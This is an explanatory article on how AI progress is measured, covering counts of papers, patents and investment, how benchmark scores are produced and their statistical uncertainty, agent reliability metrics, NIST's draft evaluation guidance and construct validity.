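# Measuring AI progress and its effects on society

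## What is measured when people measure AI

Measuring artificial intelligence (AI) means quantifying AI systems, the money and research that go into them, and the effects of their use. Universities, companies, governments and independent organisations publish test scores, counts of papers and patents, surveys of users, estimates of jobs gained and lost, and registers of accidents. Investors use some of these numbers to value companies, and legislators write others into law. Newspapers tend to report all of them as "AI progress", a phrase that covers at least four different things.

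Measuring AI can mean measuring its inputs, abilities, use or effects. Inputs are the money, researchers, computer chips and published ideas from which people build AI systems. A research ministry needs figures on inputs to set its budget, and an investor needs them to judge whether a boom has gone too far. Abilities are what a system can do when somebody sets it a task. A hospital choosing between two programs that read X-rays needs to know about abilities, as does a developer deciding whether a new model is safe to release. Use covers how many people and organisations work with AI, how often and for what, which employers need to know when they plan training. Effects are the changes in wages, health, crime or public debate that would not have happened without AI. They matter most to a legislature deciding whether to restrict or subsidise a technology. They are also the hardest to observe,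 since nobody can watch the same country go through the same years without AI.

Movement in one of the four is weak evidence of movement in another. Mishra, Clark and Perrault (2020), in *Measurement in AI Policy*, record an example from medicine. The researcher Mohsen Bayati observed that many methods for analysing medical data had looked promising in publications, yet health services had not widely adopted them. A big reason was that good performance on a metric did not carry over to real-world constraints. There is also room for advocacy in the choice of number. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *How Do Governments Track and Understand AI?* (2020), Raymond Perrault, a computer scientist at SRI International, pointed out that people who want more public funding have a reason to present figures that show underinvestment, while others can present figures that show heavy spending and great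 impact. (HAI is Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence.)

### A working vocabulary

A construct is an abstract quality that people want to measure but cannot observe directly, such as mathematical reasoning. An indicator is something observable that stands in for the construct, such as a mark in a mathematics examination. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems. For example, a benchmark might contain five hundred competition problems and give one point for each correct final answer. Each problem is called an item.

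Validity is the degree to which a measurement supports the claim based on it. The same score can be good evidence for a narrow claim and poor evidence for a broad one. In 2019, Christopher Potts of Stanford complained that readers took announcements of "human-level performance" on language tasks to be about general human capabilities, when they concerned only scores on narrowly defined benchmarks. Systems of that time could predict the next words of a sentence well and still have trouble with "Father Chrostmas is also known as", which a person would complete with "Santa Claus" despite the misspelling.

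Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. If a model works through the same five hundred problems twice, the measurement is reliable if it scores 81% and then 80%, but not if it scores 81% and then 62%. A reliable measure can still lack validity. For example, counting the words in an essay gives the same total every time but reveals little about whether the essay is good.

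Goodhart's law holds that once people aim at a measure, it stops tracking what they chose it to track. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. For example, researchers cite papers they find useful, so the number of citations roughly tracks usefulness. If universities start to promote people by their citation counts, researchers have a reason to raise those counts by any means, including some unrelated to usefulness, such as trading citations with friends. The counts then keep rising but track usefulness less closely. Mishra and colleagues report that a Microsoft Research team had borrowed techniques for fighting web spam to detect questionable citation behaviour and predatory publishers in its database of scholarly literature.

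The law can apply even when nobody cheats. When many research teams tune their systems to one public dataset, scores on it can rise faster than the systems' other abilities. The economist Susan Athey added that improving a short-term measure sometimes makes the long-term outcome worse.

### The six problems of 2020

Potts, Bayati and Athey were all speaking at a workshop that the AI Index, a yearly collection of AI statistics based at Stanford, held on 30 October 2019 for more than 150 specialists in fields from engineering to law. The participants gave over forty talks and divided into three groups, on research and development, on the economy, and on sustainable development and human rights. From the discussions Mishra and colleagues drew six problems:

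1. What is AI? Without a broadly accepted definition, organisations struggle to combine their data on research, investment and jobs.
2. What contributes to AI progress? Researchers had mostly compared algorithms by their scores on public datasets, and had dropped easy datasets for harder ones, which makes long-run comparison difficult. Interest was growing in other properties, such as robustness and the amount of data and computing a system needs.
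3. How can analysts use and improve bibliometric data, meaning data on publications, their authors and their citations?
4. How can economists measure the economic impact of AI, above all on work, when much of what firms put into AI and get out of it is intangible?
5. How can anyone measure the impact on society, including on development, diversity, human rights and security?
6. How can anyone measure the risks of deployed systems, such as deepfakes, surveillance and autonomous weapons?

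Definition and bibliometric data belong together, because every count of AI papers rests on somebody's decision about which papers are AI.

### Where AI begins and ends

Perrault told Stanford HAI that AI's boundary is hard to draw partly because the field has historically borrowed ideas from logic, linguistics and psychology. Machine learning, in which a system learns patterns from data, draws many of its foundations from statistics and optimisation. Biologists and financial analysts now apply it, and many of the advances come from them. A self-driving car depends on AI, but AI accounts for a fairly small share of the cost of building one, so it isn't obvious whether a billion dollars invested in self-driving cars is a billion dollars invested in AI.

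*Measuring artificial intelligence* (Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues, 2025) compares several government definitions of AI, which differ in what they cover. The European Union's AI Act covers machine-based systems that have some autonomy and infer from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. A 2023 California bill did not explicitly address autonomy. Within the British government, the science and technology department counts only adaptable and autonomous systems as AI, while the National Cyber Security Centre counts systems that perform tasks people associate with human intelligence.

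Agreeing on a definition of AI is not enough to count AI papers. Murdick, Dunham and Melot (2020) observe in *AI Definitions Affect Policymaking* that even a solid plain-language definition is hard to apply without specific examples of what falls inside and outside it. To count papers, someone has to write a procedure that decides from a title and abstract whether each paper qualifies, and two analysts who accept the same definition can write very different procedures.

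### Counting papers

Murdick, Dunham and Melot, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, applied three procedures for identifying AI research to the same body of English-language articles from 2010 to 2019. A search for more than a hundred AI terms and patterns found 1.08 million articles. A method from the publisher Elsevier, which uses machine learning to weight keywords by importance, found 1.42 million. CSET's own method found 1.73 million, using a language model that learned to recognise AI research from the subject labels researchers attach to their preprints. The three sets of results had 504,000 articles in common, or 18.8%. Among the most-cited one per cent of articles the overlap rose to 32%, so the procedures also differed on many prominent papers.

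CSET judged its own method the best, by an average margin of 68% on a score that rewards both finding AI articles and avoiding false alarms. But the test articles came from the same preprint server whose labels the model had learned from, so the result shows that the model reproduces the idea of AI held by that server's community. Murdick and colleagues themselves accept that people may disagree about which experts to learn from.

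Governments cared about whether China had passed the United States in AI research, and the answer depended partly on this choice. By CSET's count, China passed the United States in its share of the most-cited AI articles in 2018. The Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, had projected that this would happen in 2025. An American official reading both in 2020 could conclude either that the United States had lost its lead two years earlier or that it would keep it for another five. The two groups' sets of AI articles overlapped by only 29%, and the groups also differed in how they assigned articles to countries and handled ties in citation counts. The timing also varied by sub-field. By CSET's method, China moved ahead in computer vision in 2017 and in robotics in 2019, but had not done so in natural language processing.

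The AI Index has used several methods over the years to count the world's AI papers, and they give different totals for the same year.

| Edition | Data and scope | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | CSET, English and Chinese | 496,010 | – | – | – |
| 2024 | CSET, new method and sources | about 240,000 | 242,290 | – | – |
| 2025 | OpenAlex database, English, computer science only | – | about 203,000 | 242,740 | – |
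| 2026 | OpenAlex database, English, computer science only | – | – | about 243,000 | 257,890 |

The number of AI papers counted for 2021 fell by half between Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) and its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), though according to a footnote in the later edition the numbers "differ slightly". The direction of change can also differ between editions. In the 2023 edition, conference papers had declined since 2019, to 85,094 in 2021. In the 2024 edition, they rose from 22,727 in 2020 to 31,629 in 2021. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) then moved to another database and warned of a possible undercount, because it left out fields that use AI methods, such as the social sciences. Compared across successive editions, the headline totals show a collapse followed by stagnation, although each edition taken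 alone shows growth.

Keeping the method fixed makes figures from different years easier to compare, but changes in the underlying data can still distort a trend. China's share of AI papers fell from 23.2% in 2023 to 17.8% in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) and the edition before it. Over the same year, the share of papers with no known country rose from 20.7% to 39.3%, which Stanford HAI attributes to probable changes in the database's coverage. Among papers with a known country, China's share was about 29% in both years (23.2 / 79.3 in 2023 and 17.8 / 60.7 in 2024). If the remaining papers have a similar mix of countries, China's share of all AI papers stayed about the same.

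### Counting patents

Patents give the clearest comparison of definitions of AI on one set of data. Hötte and colleagues took all US patents granted from 1990 to 2019 and used four procedures from earlier research to identify the AI patents among them. One procedure comes from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) and another from the United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO).

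| Procedure | How it identifies an AI patent | Patents | Recent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword | Terms such as "neural networks" in the text | 54,145 | Accelerating |
| Science | Citations of scientific work | 178,004 | Slowing |
| WIPO | Keywords combined with technical classification codes | 158,652 | Accelerating |
| USPTO | A machine-learning classifier using text and citations | 595,047 | Slowing |

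In 2019, AI patents made up between 3% and 17% of all American patents, depending on the procedure used to count them. Different procedures also led to opposite conclusions about whether AI invention was speeding up.

To compare any two of the sets, Hötte and colleagues used the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of patents in both sets by the number in at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

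If two procedures each pick out 100 patents and have 40 in common, their similarity is 40 / 160, or 25%. No pair of procedures in the study had a similarity above about 20%. Of the roughly 732,000 patents that at least one procedure picked out, all four picked out 10,062, or 1.37%.

That last figure is low partly because the keyword set is so small. Even if every keyword patent had been in the other three sets, agreement could not have exceeded 54,145 / 732,000, or about 7.4%. A fairer measure is the share of keyword patents also included in all three other sets, which is 19% (10,062 of 54,145). The definitions disagree by either measure. Still, under all four, companies held at least 85% of AI patents, and invention was concentrated in a few firms.

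How to interpret a patent count also depends on what a patent is taken to indicate. China received 74.2% of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024, and the United States received 12.1%. Yet American patents received more than half of the citations to AI patents from later patents between 2010 and 2024. Stanford HAI cautions that inventors mostly cite patents from their own country and that scholars dispute how well citations track technological impact. China therefore leads in patent volume, and the United States probably leads in influence, though the evidence for the second claim is weaker.

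### Counting companies and money

Counting AI companies presents the same difficulty. Susan Woodward of Sand Hill Econometrics asked the 2019 workshop whether an AI company is one that makes AI tools, one that uses them, or both. The broadest definition covers much of the modern economy. Google describes itself as an AI company, but Perrault said in 2020 that no one really knew how much of its revenue came from AI.

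Investment figures are also confusing because they measure different things. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) compiles statistics for its mostly wealthy member countries. According to its *Measuring AI investment*, some figures are actual expenditure, while others are soft commitments, budget allocations or political plans that stretch over several years. Some cover only research and development, and others include military AI. The OECD acknowledges in *What gets measured gets managed* that there had been little progress towards a standard before 26 September 2025, when it and the European Commission released a common method.

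The method starts from national accounts, the official records of what an economy produces and spends. The OECD's *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence* describes how statisticians apply "AI intensity coefficients", which are estimates of the share of spending that belongs to AI, to areas such as software and databases, staff pay, training and telecommunications equipment. If a country spends €100 billion on software and the coefficient is 5%, its estimated AI investment in software is €5 billion. This makes countries comparable and excludes political promises from the total. The result still depends on how AI is defined, since the coefficients come partly from patent data. A statistician who took them from patents alone, and used the range that Hötte and colleagues found for 2019, could count either €3 billion or €17 billion of the same €100 billion as AI.

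### What the counts miss

Paper counts were most useful when the people who built the leading systems worked at universities and published their work. Universities released most of the significant machine-learning models until 2014. In 2025, companies released 87 of the 95 models that the research group Epoch AI classed as notable, and universities released one, Stanford HAI reports. Yet companies accounted for only 11.5% of AI papers in 2024. The number of company papers among the year's hundred most-cited fell from 19 in 2022 to 6 in 2024. The exact size of that fall is uncertain because citation rankings change as citations accumulate, but Stanford HAI noted in 2025 that many industrial laboratories were publishing less often or disclosing less when they did. Someone relying only on publication data would conclude that the field is centred in universities, although they now produce almost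 none of the leading models.

The missing information distorts trends as well as totals. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without training code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of parameters (the adjustable values that a model learns in training) for several of their most resource-intensive models. Reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, but the companies most likely to have built larger models have stopped reporting theirs. Stanford HAI judges that the reported counts probably understate real growth.

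Investment counts have a similar gap. The AI Index's widely quoted series on private investment covers deals in privately held AI companies. Our World in Data, which republishes the series, notes that it excludes companies' internal research, their capital expenditure, public funding, and all publicly traded companies. Google and Alibaba together released 23 of the notable models of 2025, but the total doesn't include what they spent on building them. A start-up also drops out of the series when it goes public, no matter how much it continues to spend. The omission of public funding matters most for China, where state-backed guidance funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023, according to the economy chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

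Counting models avoids some of the problems caused by secrecy, since a company cannot easily hide a model it sells. Epoch AI chooses notable models by hand, for advancing the state of the art, historical significance or high citation rates. It keeps adding older models it had missed, so comparing totals from different editions of the AI Index can give the wrong trend. The 2025 edition counted 40 notable models from the United States and 15 from China in 2024, and the 2026 edition counted 50 and 30 for 2025. Yet the 2026 edition, using Epoch AI's revised list, reports that releases declined in all major regions from 2024 to 2025.

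Other public sources on what companies do are closing. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a CSET project, used to combine papers, patents and hiring records into a dataset of indicators for hundreds of firms worldwide. ETO archived the dataset on 11 May 2026 and will not update it again, according to its *Documentation*.

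## How a benchmark turns answers into a score

Counts of papers, patents and investment mostly describe inputs, so people measure AI systems' abilities by giving them tasks and grading the results. A benchmark might contain 500 mathematics problems, one of which asks how many ways five people can sit in a row if two of them refuse to sit together (the answer is 72). An evaluator writes a prompt, chooses tools and a computing budget, extracts the answer from the model's output, grades it, and averages the grades to produce a score such as 74%. Each of these choices can change the score, sometimes by more than the difference between competing models' scores.

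### Prompt, tools and settings

The evaluator wraps the question in a prompt, perhaps with an instruction to put the final answer on the last line, and may also provide tools. With a programming tool, a model can list all 120 seating orders and count the permitted ones. An agent is a model with tools that runs in a loop, so that it can take many steps towards a goal. The software that runs the loop affects the result, so Epoch AI's *terminal bench* reports each score for a combination of a model and an agent program. Terminal-Bench is a set of tasks, such as repairing software, that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer.

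Elicitation refers to the prompts, tools and computing budget that an evaluator uses to get the best performance out of a model. An evaluator who wants to know whether a prompt works better for model A or model B should keep it the same for both, while one who wants to know the most that model A can do should adjust the prompt to suit that model. Adjusting it risks tuning the prompt to the quirks of the test items, which is one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), the joint guidance of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union. As a starting point, the institutes suggest exploring with two to five items, tuning on 70–80% of the items and computing the final score only on the remaining 20–30%.

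Running the same prompt twice can also give different answers, because language models normally choose each word partly at random. Evaluators can turn this randomness off, but some variation remains, for example because of how a provider's computers group incoming requests. The same model may also have materially different capabilities depending on which provider serves it.

### The computing budget

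Models process text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and evaluators usually cap the number of tokens a model may use on each item. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that raising the cap from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on two software benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro, by about 25%. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual cap. Extra computing helped most where an agent could check its own work, for instance by running code.

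A token cap cuts off long tasks first. AISI found that agents used thousands of tokens on a task a person could finish in a minute, and millions on one that would take a person an hour. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's short cybersecurity tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens. A model that fails under a tight cap may therefore simply have run out of tokens.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five benchmarks, with five runs per task in each condition. A model could submit up to 999 answers in a run. In one condition it learned after each submission whether the answer was correct, and in the other it received only an acknowledgement. Repeated submission raised scores on every benchmark, so the gains from more inference compute probably come in part from the chance to try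 again. Someone who relies on a model's first answer doesn't get that benefit.

The computer an agent runs on can change its score. According to ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six different allocations of computing resources and found a gap of 6 percentage points between the largest and smallest. Increasing resources to about three times the specified amount mainly prevented crashes unrelated to the agent's ability. Increasing them further helped agents solve problems they could not solve before. The makers of Terminal-Bench later used Anthropic's method to set the time, processor and memory limits for version 4.0, which had fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

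### Extraction and grading

A model usually surrounds its final answer with other text, sometimes a page of reasoning, so a program has to extract the answer. Suppose the correct answer is 72, and the model ends with "72 of the 120 possible orders". A program that takes the last number in the text would extract 120 and mark the answer wrong. If this happened to 3% of a model's correct answers, a true accuracy of 74% would appear as 71.8%.

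Grading by exact match compares the extracted answer with a key. It requires few resources and gives the same result every time, but suits only questions with one short answer. For software, evaluators usually run tests on what the agent produced, but these tests can be faulty. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, including instructions that specified too much and tests that specified too little. When they repaired the tasks and compared 19 agents, scores rose by up to 12 points. The ranking hardly changed, and its correlation with the original ranking was 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order. The defects had therefore distorted estimates of the agents' abilities far more than comparisons between agents.

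When answers vary too much to be graded with an answer key or a test, another language model can act as judge. McFadyen and colleagues used a small OpenAI model to grade answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, and to award partial credit on HealthBench using criteria that physicians had written. A judge's errors change models' scores and tend to narrow the gaps between them. If a judge passes 10% of wrong answers and fails 2% of right ones, two models with true accuracies of 74% and 70% will score 75.1% and 71.6%, which shrinks the gap from 4 points to 3.5. The International Network therefore advises evaluators to check a sample of the judge's verdicts against human ones.

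People can grade every answer themselves, but this is slow and expensive, so they more often audit a sample. The National Fair Housing Alliance, an American civil rights organisation, tested whether language models steered homebuyers by race. Its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* reports that manual audits exposed invented content and faulty prompt templates that automated scoring had missed. The letter also warns that a company may withdraw the model that serves as judge, which would break the evaluation.

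### The standard error of a score

Once every item has a grade, the score is usually the average. A different set of 500 problems would have given a slightly different average, and the standard error estimates the typical size of that difference. For a model that answers each of *n* items once and gets a proportion *p* right, the formula is:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 74% on 500 items has a standard error of √(0.74 × 0.26 / 500) = 0.0196, or about 2 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 70% to 78%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items. As a rule of thumb, the International Network advises keeping only 20–30% of items for the final score. On a 500-item benchmark, that leaves 100 to 150 items, and the standard error of a 74% score grows to between 3.6 and 4.4 points. An evaluator with a very large set of items can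 tune on a smaller share and keep more for the final score.

Suppose a second model scores 70% on the same 500 items, with a standard error of 2.05 points. The standard error of the difference depends on *r*, the correlation between the two models' results across items:

SE(difference) = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

If the results are independent, *r* is 0 and the standard error of the difference is 2.8 points. The 4-point gap is then about 1.4 standard errors, and two equally able models would show a gap at least that large about 16% of the time. If the results correlate at 0.5, because both models tend to solve the easy items and miss the hard ones, the standard error falls to 2.0 points. The gap is then about 2 standard errors, and equally able models would show one at least that large only about 5% of the time.

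The improvement comes from comparing the models item by item. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, the stronger model alone solves about 61 items and the weaker model alone solves about 41. If the results were independent, those figures would be about 111 and 91. The lead is 20 items in both cases, but it is more convincing when the models' results differ on 102 items than when they differ on 202. A reader can make this paired comparison only if the evaluator publishes results for each item, because the correlation can't be calculated from the two averages.

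Many gaps on leaderboards are much smaller than 4 points. An evaluator would need nearly 8,000 items to put a 1-point gap two standard errors from zero, even with a correlation of 0.5. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, with at least five attempts at each. According to *terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill*, a post on the forum LessWrong, 24 of the 25 gaps between neighbouring agents on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard were small enough to be noise. The agents ranked fifth to thirteenth all scored between 62% and 67%.

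A standard error covers only the variation that enters its formula, so it does not include the 6 points Anthropic gained by changing the computer or the 12 points Buchanan and colleagues gained by repairing tasks.

### These items or all items like them

A score of 74% can describe how well the model does on these 500 problems, or estimate how well it would do on all problems of the same kind. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues call the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement agency, published the paper in February 2026 as NIST AI 800-3.

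The two quantities can have very different margins of error. A model that always solves 370 of the 500 problems and always fails the other 130 has a benchmark accuracy of exactly 74%, with no uncertainty, because any repeat would give the same result. Its generalized accuracy still has a standard error of 2 points, because another 500 problems might have been easier or harder. Running the model more often on the same problems would not reduce that error. If a model instead has a 74% chance of solving any problem, five attempts at each would cut the standard error from 2 points to 0.9 for both kinds of accuracy.

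The simple formula above suits generalized accuracy. NIST's *New Report* explains that the formula gives too wide an interval for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models in NIST's tests may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. An evaluator could then correctly report that one model did better on the test but lack good evidence that it is better at that kind of question.

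Keller and colleagues propose estimating generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), a statistical method that other fields have long used. In a simple version, the chance *p* that an AI system answers an item correctly depends on the system's ability *a* and the item's difficulty *d*:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − d

A system with an ability of 1.5 has an 82% chance on an item of difficulty 0 and a 38% chance on an item of difficulty 2. The method estimates all abilities and difficulties together, usually assuming that the difficulties follow a bell curve. Because every system's answers help estimate each item's difficulty, the method can give narrower margins of error from the same data. NIST found this in tests of 22 language models on three benchmarks, and the estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from plain averaging. The method requires more assumptions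 than plain averaging does, and evaluators can check some of them against the data.

A GLMM also gives information that an average does not. On GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions, chemistry questions were especially hard for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to difficulty for the models. A GLMM can also separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. For example, a group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent when a question was repeated, but their success varied more from question to question.

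### Success on repeated runs

An average also doesn't show how reliably a system succeeds on repeated attempts. If an agent has a 90% chance of completing a task and its attempts are independent, it has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of completing the task five times in a row. The same attempts can therefore produce very different scores, depending on how the evaluator combines the results.

| Rule for combining five attempts | Agent with a 70% chance per attempt | Agent with a 90% chance per attempt |
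|---|---|---|
| Average | 70% | 90% |
| At least one success (pass@5) | 99.8% | 99.999% |
| At least three successes | 84% | 99% |
| Five successes | 17% | 59% |

Pass@5 is suitable when someone can easily recognise a correct answer, as when tests can check a computer program. It is less suitable for an airline whose agent issues refunds, because the airline needs to know how often all five attempts succeed.

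The figure of 59% assumes that the agent has the same 90% chance on every task. An agent that always completes nine tasks out of ten and always fails the tenth has the same average, but succeeds five times in a row on 90% of tasks. Its owner can also find the tenth task and give it to a person. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a study by Princeton researchers, measure this difference with what they call outcome consistency:

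C = average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)²

Here p̂ is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded on a task. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails on it, and 0 if the agent succeeds half the time. Two agents that both average 70% can therefore score differently: one that always succeeds on the same 70% of tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1, while one that has a 70% chance of succeeding on each task scores 0.16.

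With only five runs per task, chance makes agents look more consistent on this measure than they are. An agent that succeeds at random half the time would score 0.2 on average instead of 0. The measure also depends more on accuracy than Rabanser and colleagues suggest, since an agent that succeeds in 90% of all runs cannot score below 0.64.

Outcome consistency is one of twelve metrics in the study, which borrows from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous. The metrics cover four aspects of reliability:

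- Consistency is whether an agent gets similar results, by similar steps and at similar cost, when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is whether it copes with faulty tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its rate of success.
- Safety is how often it breaks set rules, and how much harm results.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score, because an average could conceal a rare catastrophe.

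Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, sent to NIST in March 2026, describes more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only marginally. Agents often coped well with technical faults, such as a tool that failed to respond, but could fail when someone reworded a request. Most agents' confidence was a poor guide to which tasks they would get right. Some of this apparent overconfidence came from bad grading, however. Removing tasks with known grading errors from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, improved predictability scores for almost every agent.

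The Princeton researchers call these findings preliminary because they cover a limited set of benchmarks and models older than those of late 2026. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved hard tasks more reliably when they had large budgets. The two results are compatible, since a model can succeed more often on hard tasks and still be sensitive to wording or predict its own success poorly.

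### NIST's draft guidance

The document on which the Princeton researchers commented, NIST AI 800-2, is a draft of voluntary practices for automated benchmark evaluations. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation released it on 30 January 2026. As NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains, it is mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems, and its practices fall into three groups:

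1. Before testing, evaluators define what they want to measure and how they will use the results. They then choose benchmarks and document whether each one measures the ability directly or only stands in for it.
2. To run the test, they design a procedure that allows fair comparison, resembles real use and keeps costs under control. They also track results and look for bugs.
3. Afterwards, they analyse the results statistically, share details and data, and limit their claims to what the test supports.

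*NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that NIST considers the choice of whether to allow internet access especially important, because a model may search for the answers online. NIST also recommends publishing confidence intervals or standard errors with scores.

The Princeton researchers asked NIST to make reliability an objective alongside capability. The draft treats the number of attempts per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, but the researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement. They also want evaluators to reword prompts, introduce faults, record the agent's confidence and release transcripts of its work. They argue that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person but not to work alone. NFHA and 17 other organisations asked NIST to include tests for discrimination in areas such as housing, lending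 and employment.

Comments on the draft closed on 31 March 2026. In early December, NIST's list of the centre's announcements included no final version. The International Network based its July guidance on the draft. NIST has since renamed the centre CAISSI, and in November it published a separate draft on uplift studies, which are experiments that compare people working with and without AI. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces that draft, which is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

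## Whether a score measures the ability it is named after

Adding items to a benchmark makes its score more precise, but does not show that the score measures the ability it is named after. If a benchmark of "mathematical reasoning" mostly rewards careful reading, more items only give a more precise estimate of careful reading.

Psychologists faced this problem in tests of intelligence and anxiety long before AI researchers did. They use the term "construct validity" for how well the evidence supports the claim that a score measures a particular construct, such as intelligence or anxiety.

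### Origins in psychology

The term "construct validity" came from a committee of the American Psychological Association, which worked from 1950 to 1954 on what publishers should investigate before releasing a test. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, explained the idea at length in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955).

Some tests don't have to be interpreted as measuring an underlying trait, or construct. An employer may not care whether applicants can arrange blocks, as long as a block test predicts how well they will work, and one correlation can show whether it does. A test of anxiety is harder to validate because no single observation settles how anxious a person is. Cronbach and Meehl imagined a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety, but it might also measure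 academic ambition. If scores also correlate at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, and hardly at all with career goals or social class, ambition becomes an unlikely explanation.

Validating a test means deriving predictions from a theory of the construct and checking them. Cronbach and Meehl used the term "nomological network" for the laws that tie a construct to observations and to other constructs. They also insisted that validity is a matter of degree, and showed how to put rough bounds on it. The square of a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. Suppose a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which creativity by definition excludes. At least 16% of the variation in its scores (0.40²) is then irrelevant. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory task that calls for creativity, at least 36% is probably relevant.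 The share that reflects creativity would then lie between 36% and 84%.

### Four kinds of evidence for a mathematics benchmark

Content validity is the degree to which a test's items cover the construct. A set of 500 competition problems, all of them algebra, has little content validity as a measure of mathematical reasoning. Even a broad set can leave gaps. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) give the example of benchmarks that reuse the American Invitational Mathematics Examination in *Measuring what Matters*. Contestants may not use calculators, so the examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, and success on these problems does not show that a model can handle larger numbers.

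Predictive validity is the degree to which scores predict something outside the test. An insurer could rank ten models by their scores on a benchmark of competition mathematics problems and check whether the higher-ranked ones make fewer errors in pricing policies. Predicting scores on more competition problems would not be enough. Cronbach and Meehl also argue that if coaching raises pupils' test scores but doesn't improve their school work, the test is a poor measure of intellectual ability. Similarly, if extra training on competition problems raises a model's score but doesn't reduce its pricing errors, the score is poor evidence of general mathematical ability.

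Convergent validity requires scores to correlate with other measures of the same ability. MATH, a set of competition problems, and FrontierMath, a much harder set, are both meant to measure mathematical ability, so models that do well on one should tend to do well on the other. Discriminant validity requires weaker correlations with measures of different abilities. If MATH scores correlate as strongly with scores on a history quiz as with scores on FrontierMath, the scores give no evidence of a separate mathematical ability.

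Reading wrong answers can also help show whether a test measures the ability it is named after. Cronbach and Meehl observed that if students often misread the questions on a mathematics test, a low score may not indicate weak mathematics. An evaluator can check a model's transcripts for misread questions too.

### From psychology to AI

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applied this framework to software that makes decisions about people. One of its examples is software that selected patients for American health programmes offering extra help to those who needed it most. The software used the cost of a patient's care as an indicator of need, so it could predict costs accurately and still select the wrong people. Black patients had less access to care, so less was spent on them than on white patients with similar needs, and in one system they made up only 18% of the patients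 selected.

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) made the same criticism of benchmarks in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. The title comes from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world, with rooms as arbitrary as "The Carrot Room". They compared this museum to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a set of English-language tasks. Researchers treated rising scores on these benchmarks as progress towards general vision or general language understanding. Raji and colleagues argued that any dataset is finite and specific, and that benchmark makers had often picked tasks because they were easy to obtain.

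The complaint about how tasks were picked is the stronger of the two. Opinion polls are also finite, but they support claims about whole countries because pollsters sample systematically from a defined population. GLUE's developers had no comparable list of everything that counts as understanding language. Raji and colleagues accept that such benchmarks have uses, such as comparing methods on a fixed task, but object to the general claims people base on them.

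### A review of 445 benchmarks

Raji and colleagues argued from two main cases, while Bean and colleagues checked how common such weaknesses are. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, mostly from 2024 or earlier, and searched the titles and abstracts for language model benchmarks. A language model screened the 2,189 matches, and 29 experts then read the 522 that remained and kept 445. For each paper, the experts recorded what the benchmark was meant to measure, which tasks and scoring it used, and what its makers concluded.

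| What the makers did | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they wanted to measure | 78.2% |
| Offered evidence that the benchmark was valid | 53.4% |
| Compared it with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
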